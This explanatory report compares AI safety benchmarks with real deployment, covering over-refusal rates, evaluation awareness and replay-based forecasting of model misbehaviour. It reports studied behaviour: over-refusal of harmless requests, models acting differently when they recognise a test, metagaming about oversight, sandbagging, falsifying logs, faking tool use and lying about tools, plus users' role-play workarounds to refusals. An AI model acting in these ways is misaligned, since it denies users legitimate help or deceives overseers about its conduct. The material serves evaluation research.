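Suppose a model refuses 20 percent of trick prompts and 0.05 percent of other requests, and requests like the trick prompts make up 0.5 percent of traffic. All the requests are harmless.

| | Requests | Refusal rate | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that look dangerous | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| Everything else | 99,500 | 0.05% | about 50 |
| All traffic | 100,000 | 0.15% | about 150 |

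Two-thirds of the refusals come from dangerous-sounding requests, which make up only one request in 200. The benchmark's refusal rate of 20 percent is useful to developers trying to find and fix the weakness, and to people whose work involves such requests. A toxicologist who asks dangerous-sounding questions half the time would be refused about 10 percent of the time. A developer can use the overall rate of 0.15 percent to estimate how many refusals users encounter in total.

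As with the invented citations discussed earlier, a new model could do better on the trick prompts and still refuse more requests overall. A benchmark made only of trick prompts cannot detect an overall increase in refusals.

### Refusals in system cards and public logs

Developers report some results on harmless requests in system cards, the documents that describe their tests of new models. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias. The card for Sonnet 5 reports results similar to those of earlier models in the same areas. These results come from test prompts about sensitive subjects, so they don't measure how often the released product refuses users' requests.

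In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) analyzed real requests from two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration site where visitors could choose among many models in 2023. A grader labeled the models' replies and counted refusals for reasons of safety, policy or lack of capability.

| Model | Collection | Share of replies that were refusals |
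|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | WildChat | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat | 5.7% |
| GPT-4 | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 10.1% |
| Llama 13B, without chat or safety training | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 11.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat version | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 21.8% |

These rates are far higher than the 0.15 percent in the invented example, partly because the users were unusual. Kireyev warns that both sites attracted enthusiasts and people testing the models. In the WildChat sample for GPT-4o, an automated moderation tool gave 39 percent of opening messages a risk score above 0.01, a low threshold but one that ordinary requests rarely reach. The figure for GPT-4.1 mini was 82 percent.

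### Why logs can overstate over-refusal

A refusal in a log may be correct, because the user may have asked for help with a crime or for something the model cannot do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found refusals in 138 of 450 programming conversations from WildChat (30.7 percent). The researchers had selected conversations in which users seemed to misunderstand the assistant's abilities, for example by expecting it to have internet access. A model is correct to decline to open a web page it cannot reach, but the paper also found refusals with incorrect explanations.

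The Llama 13B result suggests the same conclusion. The grader labeled 11.8 percent of the model's replies as refusals, a larger share than for GPT-4, but Llama 13B had no safety training, so too much of it can hardly be the cause. Some of these labels may be wrong. When Kireyev used a different grader on risky opening messages to GPT-4o mini, the number of replies labeled as refusals fell from 978 to 339. Kireyev suggests that GPT-4o mini often gives soft refusals, which decline one thing and offer another, and graders may disagree about those.

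Persistent users can also raise the number of refusals. In a set of risky WildChat conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 8.7 percent of opening messages, but 12 percent of all its replies were refusals. Of the users who wrote something after a refusal, 78 percent repeated the request or tried to get around the refusal. Others sent an empty message, which made the model try again. A user who gets three refusals for one request adds three to the total, so an analyst measuring how many requests fail should count each request once.

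### Requests blocked by a filter

Some refusals come from a classifier, a separate program that screens messages before or while the model replies. If a benchmark or log records only whether the user got an answer, these refusals look like the model's. In Jordan's tests, a classifier blocked 794 of the 7,664 prompts to Opus 5, and the model refused 790. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier blocked 17.4 percent of prompts and Opus 5 refused another 6.2 percent, so almost three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal came from the classifier. Training the model to refuse less would not have unblocked those prompts.

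Filters may block very little traffic overall but much of what some specialists ask. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to stop users from extracting dangerous information. The filters did not refuse a significant amount of user traffic, and they wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. But they wrongly flagged 26.05 percent of the chemistry questions in GPQA, which are harder. If questions like those made up 0.1 percent of traffic, the errors would add 0.026 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, but chemists asking them would be wrongly refused about a quarter of the time.

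*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which studied a later version of the filters, measured refusals during each system's first week in production and judged the final system's rate acceptable. An advantage of measuring for only one week is that few users have had time to change their habits, but the measurement also misses any later effects on what people ask.

Claude Fable 5 is a rare case with figures from both tests and real use. When its filters are triggered, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, recorded this fallback on roughly 8 percent of tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. In real use, more than 95 percent of sessions had no fallback, according to early Anthropic data quoted in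 Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

The 8 percent figure counts tasks and the figure of at most 5 percent counts sessions, so the two rates are probably further apart than they look. If each session had 20 messages, each with the same independent chance of triggering the filters, 5 percent of sessions would correspond to about 0.26 percent of messages. Whether a fallback counts as a refusal also depends on the definition, because the user still gets an answer. Vals AI published one set of scores with the fallback answers accepted and another with every refusal counted as a failure.

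Filters also change between releases. Anthropic reports that the filters on Fable 5.1 block fewer legitimate uses than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A reported refusal rate for a product therefore needs to include the date and a description of the filters, as well as the model's name.

### Why logs can understate over-refusal

Some users leave after a refusal. Simply comparing users who got a refusal with those who got an answer would exaggerate the effect of refusals, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies. Kireyev's method uses the randomness in how models choose words, which can lead a model to refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. In one log, ten conversations opened with the same request for a story, and GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once. Kireyev compared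 how often users sent another message after refusals and after answers, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the prompt. For Koala 13B, an open model, the adjustment shrank the apparent effect of a refusal from 21 percentage points to 3.

In seven of the 13 combinations of model and log with enough data, refusals had a clear effect, lowering the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. For GPT-4o on general WildChat traffic, the drop was 7.6 points. The method works poorly for a model that nearly always refuses the same prompts, because there are too few answers to compare with the refusals. The main results therefore exclude Llama 2 13B, which refused 68 percent of risky opening messages.

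Most users who continue a conversation after a refusal try again. In these logs, 58 percent of the messages that followed a refusal repeated or reworded the request, and another 20 percent used tactics such as asking the model to play a character without restrictions. If the reworded request succeeds, an analyst who grades whole conversations by their outcome will count a success and miss the extra effort the user made.

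Kireyev measured only whether people continued the same conversation. Some people who are refused may also learn not to ask again, which would lower the refusal rate in later logs even if the model stayed the same. For example, 1,000 people might ask a model about medication doses each month, and the model might always refuse the same 200. If half of those 200 stop asking, the next month's logs will contain 100 refusals in 900 requests, and the refusal rate will have fallen from 20 to 11 percent.

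People may also avoid a subject because they have heard about refusals. The LessWrong post *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 the system card* discusses a safeguard that was triggered by 0.03 percent of queries and in 0.1 percent of organizations. It argues that the harm would be much greater if many more users worried about the safeguard and became suspicious of any odd answer. The post does not measure how many users react this way, and logs alone could not show it because they do not record questions that people decided not to ask.

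Refusal counts can also be too low because they leave out partial answers. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on synthetic prompts about biological research, ranging from harmless to risky. The models refused 30.2 percent outright or indirectly. Including partial answers and replies that did not respond to the question raised the figure to 47.3 percent. Counting stock phrases can miss complete refusals too. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) checked 160 replies and found that phrase counting caught only 57.5 percent of the complete refusals, missing replies that declined in other words. The researchers had altered the model's internal activity to change how often it refused, which made some of the text incoherent, so phrase counting may work better on ordinary replies.

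### Which comparisons between models hold up

None of these studies tested one model on both trick prompts and harmless real requests with the same grader. The closest substitute is to combine Cui and colleagues' published scores with Kireyev's logs, since the two have three OpenAI model versions in common. The WildChat figures cover only conversations with a risky opening message, and some of those requests deserved a refusal.

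| Model version | OR-Bench-Hard-1K | WildChat, first replies | WildChat, all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 38.4% | 8.7% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 12.1% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 13.0% | 13.0% | 10.4% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about three times as many of the hard prompts as the other two models, yet it refused the smallest share of opening messages in WildChat. If the analyst counts every reply, it again has the highest rate. The matching 13 percent figures for GPT-4o are a coincidence, since one is a share of synthetic prompts meant to be harmless and the other is a share of messages that include real requests for harmful content. The models also served different users in different months, so the logs are not enough to establish which model was most cautious.

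Rankings of models from different companies can reverse even within OR-Bench. On the full set, an early GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 34.7 percent of prompts and Claude 3 Opus refused 9 percent. On the hard subset, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57.4 percent and Claude 3 Opus refused 91 percent. The bias of tests built from past failures probably explains part of the reversal, because the hard prompts were selected partly using refusals by Claude 3 Opus but not by the early GPT-3.5 Turbo. Cui and colleagues say that the hard subset amplifies refusal rates and the full set is closer to regular use.

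Rankings within a model family are more consistent between the full and hard sets. The three Claude 3 models rank in the same order on both, as do the three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the Mistral models, and the Qwen models. Llama 2 is an exception, because its largest version refused the least on the full set and the most on the hard one.

Large differences can also persist across tests by different teams. In Jordan's study, Haiku 4.5 refused more often than the other five models on each of the four largest collections of harmless prompts, not counting filter blocks. Opus 5 refused the least on OR-Bench-Hard, but it has only the fourth-lowest rate if filter blocks count as refusals. On EVOREFUSE, adding the blocks raises its rate from 2.2 to 12.3 percent, slightly above Haiku 4.5's 11.9 percent. The combined rate matters to a user who wants an answer, but a developer deciding whether to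 retrain the model or adjust the filter needs separate rates for model refusals and filter blocks.

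## Models that recognize a test

A model may respond differently to the same request when it looks like part of a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, or its stated belief that someone is. If this awareness changes the model's replies, the rates of a behavior in tests and deployment will differ even after an analyst matches the requests, the pressure and the users.

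A model that recognizes a safety test may look safer than it is because it refuses a harmful request that it would have carried out for a user. It may also look more dangerous than it is because it treats the request as an exercise without consequences and complies. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, found signs of the second pattern. They wrote 150 harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript, in two versions, one naming a real institution such as Stanford University and the other an invented one such as "Test University". The model QwQ-32B carried out 36.2 percent of the tasks with real names and 69.7 percent of those with invented names, and two other models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. The models may have complied more often with invented names because they recognized a test, or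 because forging a transcript from a university that does not exist does less harm.

### Three measures of awareness

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways, and a model can score close to 100 percent on one measure and zero on another.

- Detection when asked: a model reads a transcript and classifies it as a test or as real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that leading models did this far better than chance.
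- Stated awareness: a grader checks whether the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying, mentions that it is in a test.
- Metagaming: the model reasons about how someone might score or oversee it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, define this as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the story of the scenario. A model that follows an instruction because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, even if it never considers whether it is in a test.

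Williams and colleagues applied all three measures to GPT-5.2. The replayed traffic in the table is new replies that GPT-5.2 wrote to the openings of real conversations.

| | Detected as a test when asked | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Alignment tests: scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
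| Alignment tests: reward hacking (cheating to pass a task) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (software engineering) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench (software engineering) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

Most of the tests had obvious giveaways in their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from users who wanted help with school assignments or were informally trying out its abilities, and in the latter case the label "test" was partly correct.

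Other cues matter in longer scenarios. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Making a fictional company's emails more convincing may therefore do little to reduce awareness if nobody would assign the task.

A detection rate near 100 percent is better evidence that the transcripts can be recognized as tests than that GPT-5.2 recognized a test while replying. A separate copy of the model classified the transcripts after reading them in full, and only because the researchers asked. That copy was almost always right about the AIME problems, but the copy that solved them never mentioned an alignment test and seldom reasoned about scoring.

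The 26.8 percent figure for stated awareness also depends heavily on one test. About 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming samples came from a test of whether the model would sabotage safety research, where the rate of stated awareness was 43.7 percent and the rate of metagaming was 96.5 percent. In the other 14 scheming tests combined, the rates were about 1.8 and 11 percent, and eight of those tests produced no stated awareness. Even 1.8 percent is about 100 times the rate in production, but the 26.8 percent figure does not mean that GPT-5.2 typically identifies alignment tests in a quarter of its attempts.

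### Recognizing a test and acting on it

None of these measures shows that a model behaved differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes recognizing a test from acting on that recognition. It cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1 percent.

Williams and colleagues had a monitor read GPT-5.2's reasoning and rate how much metagaming affected its decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in production, mostly because metagaming was much rarer in production. If replies without metagaming scored zero, the average among replies with it would be about 82 in the scheming tests, 96 in the reward-hacking tests and 67 in production. However, the monitor can only judge what the reasoning appears to show, and the model might have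 acted the same way without metagaming.

Changes over the course of training are no clearer. While OpenAI trained its o3 model to be more capable, stated awareness in alignment tests rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. In one of those tests, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined closely, the rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change. They also compared a late stage of that training with the released model:

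| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |

If o3 behaved well because of metagaming, misaligned actions should have become more common in the first test and rarer in the second. The opposite happened in both. But OpenAI had also given o3 safety training in the meantime, which could have changed both rates independently of metagaming. A model can also guess wrongly what a test rewards. For example, it may recognize an alignment test and conclude that the right answer is to follow every instruction.

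### Experiments that change what the model is told or writes

*Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how models' own values bias their answers, tested the effect of recognition by adding a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behavior. Almost all models then mentioned being tested more often and showed much less bias. The paper infers that unstated awareness of being tested was probably not causing the original bias, since the note would then have added no information. The result also suggests that a test that is easy to recognize would understate this bias in deployment. However, the note might act as a warning to behave well, which a model that recognizes a test on its own would not receive.

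Other researchers edit the model's chain of thought. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that inserting or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which such edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

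The disagreement may arise partly because "this is a test" can mean different things. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) studied Qwen3-32B on 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they most often led the model to say it was being tested. The model refused 34.7 percent of the time when it did not mention a test, 42.6 percent when it wrote that the user was testing its capabilities, and 79.8 percent when it wrote that the user was testing its safety.

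These differences could come from the prompts, since the most alarming requests may make the model more likely both to refuse and to mention safety tests. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore took reasoning that did not mention a test, inserted a sentence beginning "Wait, the user might be testing", and let the model continue. They did this 50 times for each of 52 prompts.

| How the inserted sentence ended | Refusals |
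|---|---|
| "my ability to follow complex instructions" | 48.8% |
| "me for capabilities" | 55.9% |
| "me" | 58.7% |
| "me for safety" | 61.7% |
| "my ability to refuse" | 70.7% |

Refusal rates for the first and last endings differ by 21.9 percentage points, but the last ending is close to an instruction to refuse. The rates for the more neutral pair, "for capabilities" and "for safety", differ by about 6 points. All the insertions raised the refusal rate above the 42.3 percent in the original replies. That may be partly because any sentence starting with "Wait" prompts the model to reconsider. The experiment had no insertion that started with "Wait" but didn't mention a test.

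Removing the sentence that mentions a test was less informative. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut off the reasoning just before that sentence, the model wrote something similar in 66 percent of continuations, usually within a few sentences. The prompt and earlier reasoning apparently lead the model to mention a test, so deleting one sentence doesn't remove the cause.

### Experiments that change the model's internal activity

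Researchers can also steer a model, which means changing its internal activity to make a chosen property stronger or weaker. Abdelnabi and Salem steered three models toward and away from test awareness, gave them harmful tasks that named real institutions, and counted how many each model carried out.

| Model | Unchanged | Steered away from awareness | Steered toward awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
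| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Recognizing a test seems to make QwQ and Distill-Qwen more willing to do harm. In Qwen3, however, suppressing that recognition doubles the rate of harmful behavior. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more.

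Such results do not show that awareness matters if steering also changes something else that affects behavior. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found that it does. They identified neurons in QwQ-32B whose activity differed when the model wrote about being in a test, then held those neurons at their average level from the rest of the reasoning. Mentions of tests almost disappeared, and refusals fell. But the refusal rate also fell, from 56.5 to 46.4 percent, on questions where the model mentioned no test either before or after the change. Holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons steady lowered that rate only to 54.5 percent.

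Feng and colleagues then divided the overall fall in refusals by cause. The missing text about tests explained 4 to 10 percent of it. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to the internal signal for refusal, which doesn't depend on whether the model recognizes a test. Unstated awareness of being tested could explain at most the remaining 39 to 47 percent.

The two steering studies' results for QwQ-32B also conflict, although both studies used tasks taken from or modeled on the same benchmark, AgentHarm. Suppressing awareness made the model carry out fewer harmful tasks in Abdelnabi and Salem's experiment but refuse less often in Feng and colleagues' experiment. The direction of the effect evidently depends on the steering method as well as the model, so neither result reliably shows how much behavior in a test differs from behavior in deployment.

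### Awareness that the model does not state

A model's awareness that it is being tested can affect its behavior even when its chain of thought never mentions a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, a kind of label in Python code, more often in contexts that looked like tests. After they removed every detected mention of a test from one model's reasoning, it still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in those contexts. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the experiment does not show how often unstated awareness affects behavior in released models.

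Models might also learn what tests look like from the many papers and posts that describe them. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) trained three models on synthetic documents describing typical features of tests, such as ethical dilemmas and placeholder names. On AgentHarm, refusals rose from 9.7 to 30.7 percent for Nemotron and from 8 to 22.7 percent for Qwen3, but fell from 50 to 43.4 percent for GLM 4.7 Flash. Across the safety benchmarks, Nemotron and Qwen3 refused about 9 percentage points more often on average, even when they never mentioned a test. Nemotron's refusals of the harmless trick prompts in OR-Bench's hard set also rose, from 4.5 to 12.2 percent. All of these results come from benchmarks, so they don't show whether the models also became more cautious with real users. If they did, the benchmarks would still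 predict deployment correctly.

Researchers cannot yet reliably tell from a model's internal activity whether it has recognized a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal in each of six open-weight models that partly separated test prompts from real ones. The signal barely predicted which prompts would lead the model to mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. It may not represent awareness, since *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that detectors of this kind respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks.

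### Separating awareness from base rates and pressure

The direction of a gap between stress tests and deployment logs is a useful first check on whether test recognition could explain it. Stress tests for violence, sycophancy and emotional reliance show far more failures than logs do. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test would show fewer, so this kind of awareness cannot explain those gaps and may be making them look smaller. However, awareness often seems to increase refusals, so it could inflate the over-refusal rate on trick prompts. But the largest change in Deckenbach and colleagues' over-refusal results was less than threefold, while base rates can easily produce a gap of a hundredfold or more.

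A larger effect can also hide the effect of test awareness. Suppose a model fails half as often when cues reveal a test, and high-pressure requests make up 1 percent of real traffic.

| Failure rate (invented) | With test cues | Without test cues |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure requests | 10% | 20% |
| Ordinary requests | 1% | 2% |

A stress test made only of high-pressure requests with cues would give a rate of 10 percent, while the deployed rate would be 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.2 percent. The cues make the model behave better in the test, but it still looks worse there because high-pressure requests make up only 1 percent of real traffic. Reweighting the rates measured with cues to match real traffic would correct for this difference but not for the effect of the cues, so it would give 1.1 percent, half the true figure.

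Awareness is therefore the better explanation when a gap remains between matched requests given to the same model, with the same system prompt and grader, and the gap changes with the test cues. To check this, a developer could make two edited versions of each real request in a sample. One would add test cues, such as exam-style formatting or a file to submit, and the other would make equally large edits that do not suggest a test. The same model would answer all three versions. Base rates could not cause a difference, because the underlying requests would be identical. Human raters could confirm that the edits had not added pressure or changed the stakes, which replacing Stanford with "Test University" does. The developer could then remove the cues from existing test prompts and see whether the difference reverses.

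## Replaying real conversations to forecast deployed behavior

A developer can remove several differences between tests and deployment by trying a new model on conversations that real users have already had. In OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, an unreleased model writes the next reply to a prefix, which is a real conversation up to and including a chosen user message. If the prefixes are a random sample of traffic, the share of bad replies is a forecast of how often the model will misbehave in use. Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll described an early form of the method on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025. Williams and colleagues then tested it on the GPT-5 series, comparing forecast rates of misbehavior for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with the rates observed after release.

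### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has six steps.

1. Sample prefixes. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep the conversation before each one and delete everything after it.
2. Generate replies. The new model answers each prefix in an environment that imitates the product.
3. Audit the replies. An automated system searches them for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
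4. Freeze the graders. The researchers add any new kinds to the list and fix the grader's instructions for each one.
5. Forecast. The share of replies that the grader flags is the predicted rate for the released model.
6. Check. After release, the same graders label the model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as graphic violence and emotional reliance. Most of the other nine are forms of deception or cheating, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. A version of GPT-5 graded only the final reply in each conversation.

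The method includes an audit because a grader finds only what it has been told to look for. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the study period. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The researchers later audited simulated replies from GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have caught the problem before release. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it rests on a single, fairly common behavior.

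Replaying holds the users' requests and the earlier conversation fixed, so only the model's reply changes. It also gives the model few signs that it is in a test, and GPT-5.2 classified replayed and real traffic as tests about equally often. Using the same grader before and after release makes the rates of flagged replies comparable. However, if many flags are false alarms, a forecast can accurately predict the number of flags and still be wrong about how often the behavior occurs.

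Replaying a single turn cannot show how the user would have answered the new model, or where the conversation would have gone. The older model wrote all the earlier replies, so a replay can miss failures that the new model's own earlier failures would have caused. Suppose a new model goes wrong in 10 of every 100,000 replies when the conversation has gone well so far, and each bad reply has a 50 percent chance of leading to another. In long conversations, each first failure would lead to one more on average, so the rate in production would be about 20 bad replies per 100,000. A replay would give a rate of only about 10 if the older model had rarely gone wrong in the same way. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, so such effects may be small for most of the behaviors they tracked.

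The forecasts are also rates per reply. They can't show how many users will encounter a behavior, or whether a new model will attract different users and requests.

### Stress tests against production for the same models

In Williams and colleagues' data, GPT-5.1's failure rate on the Challenging Prompts for violence was about 1,280 times its rate in production. Developers could estimate production rates without a simulation by dividing stress-test scores by 1,280 only if the ratio were the same for other models and behaviors. The table gives this ratio for five behaviors.

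| Stress-test rate ÷ production rate | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 1,180 | 1,280 | 800 | 1,230 |
| Hate | 1,030 | 420 | 120 | 150 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 370 | 690 | 580 | 0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 50 | 210 | 80 | 180 |
| Sexual content | 80 | 120 | 40 | 60 |

The ratio of the test failure rate to the production rate is stable enough for violence that a rough conversion might work, but for hate it fell by almost 90 percent in two releases. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures on the hate prompts fell from 15.9 to 2.1 percent, while the production rate only about halved, from 38.0 to 17.8 per 100,000. OpenAI may have fixed the failures covered by the test without fixing as many of the others.

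The ratio for violent wrongdoing quadrupled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 because failures rose in the stress test but fell in production. GPT-5.4 failed none of the test prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, but graders flagged 11.4 of every 100,000 of its replies in production. Dividing a test score of zero by any ratio still gives zero, so it can't predict that rate.

### How good the forecasts were

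Williams and colleagues first asked if the simulation could predict whether a behavior would become more or less common. In 13 of the 27 comparisons where the stress test also gives a prediction, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the stress test in seven.

Three of the stress test's six misses were for extremism, where every model had zero failures and the comparison was a tie. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the stress test in seven, a difference that could easily be chance. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the stress test nine. Neither did much better than a coin toss, but small changes matter less to a decision about release.

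Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Across 60 pairs of behavior and release, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically lead to a forecast of about 7 or 15.

These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some behaviors are always far more common than others. Anyone who knows that invented facts are more frequent than extremist content will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. The two methods also have nearly the same median error, about 1.5.

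| Behavior (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation anticipated the tripling in lies about tools and the fall in help with violent wrongdoing. But it forecast a slight fall in emotional reliance, which instead rose two and a half times. It also forecast that calculator hacking would almost vanish, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

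Overall, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that the simulation beat the assumption of no change (p = 0.66). It did better on 11 of the 20 behaviors. Their score measures how surprising the observed counts would be if the forecast were true. For a forecast *p* and an observed rate θ, it is:

score = −[θ log *p* + (1 − θ) log(1 − *p*)]

Lower scores are better. An error on a common behavior raises the score more than an equally large error on a rare one, so fabricated facts added almost twice as much to the total as calculator hacking, even though the forecast for fabricated facts was off by a factor of only 2.5. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better total. Because one behavior can decide the result, the p-value of 0.66 is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good.

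The simulation looks better if the comparison covers only behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its multiplicative error was smaller than that of the no-change assumption on eight of these 11 behaviors, but on only three of the other nine. Part of this contrast comes from the selection itself, because the no-change assumption is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for every behavior selected this way. A developer also cannot make this selection before release. Still, developers most need to know about large changes, which the no-change assumption can never predict.

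### The amended preregistration

Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT-5.4 study by publicly recording their forecasts and planned tests in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives the answer they want. They filed the first version on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day.

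The table gives the p-values at each stage. A low value is evidence that the simulation forecast better than the alternative.

| Stage | Against no change | Against the stress test |
|---|---|---|
| March forecasts, made before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April forecasts, made before anyone saw the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected analysis | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The corrections in the last row fixed two mistakes that the team found after seeing the results. One was in the code that turned stress-test scores into forecasts. The other was a typo that recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better, so there is no reason to suspect that the team corrected them to improve its result.

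Even so, the team does not call the 0.047 result confirmatory. Preregistering a test protects against bias only if researchers settle the analysis before they know the outcome, and here the team settled the final analysis afterward. The result is also so close to the usual 0.05 cutoff that another small correction could push it over. The March forecasts were the only ones the team made entirely before release, and they supported neither hypothesis.

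The comparison with the stress test has another weakness. To convert stress-test scores into production rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each behavior to only three points, one per earlier model. When GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4. For extremism, the predicted rate was 0.1 and the observed rate was 4.6. These two behaviors account for about 60 percent of the simulation's net advantage. This is good evidence that a stress test forecasts poorly when the model never fails it, but weaker evidence about stress tests that the model still sometimes fails.

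### Changed traffic or an unfaithful environment

A forecast can fail because people send the new model different messages, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions in which the product runs. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

observed ÷ forecast = (observed ÷ replay on new traffic) × (replay on new traffic ÷ replay on old traffic)

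In the first ratio, the model and the traffic are the same on both sides, so any gap comes from the environment. In the second, only the traffic differs. The two errors can partly cancel. If the environment makes a behavior look three times too rare and the old traffic makes it look twice too common, the forecast will be too low by a factor of only 1.5.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changed traffic can therefore explain at most that much of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, and the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software that serves ChatGPT, which they have since fixed.

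This is better for OpenAI than the reverse, because a company can fix its own software but cannot know what people will ask next month. It can still limit the error from changed traffic by using the most recent conversations. But the finding covers only successive models in one product, and a major new feature could cause a much larger change in what people ask.

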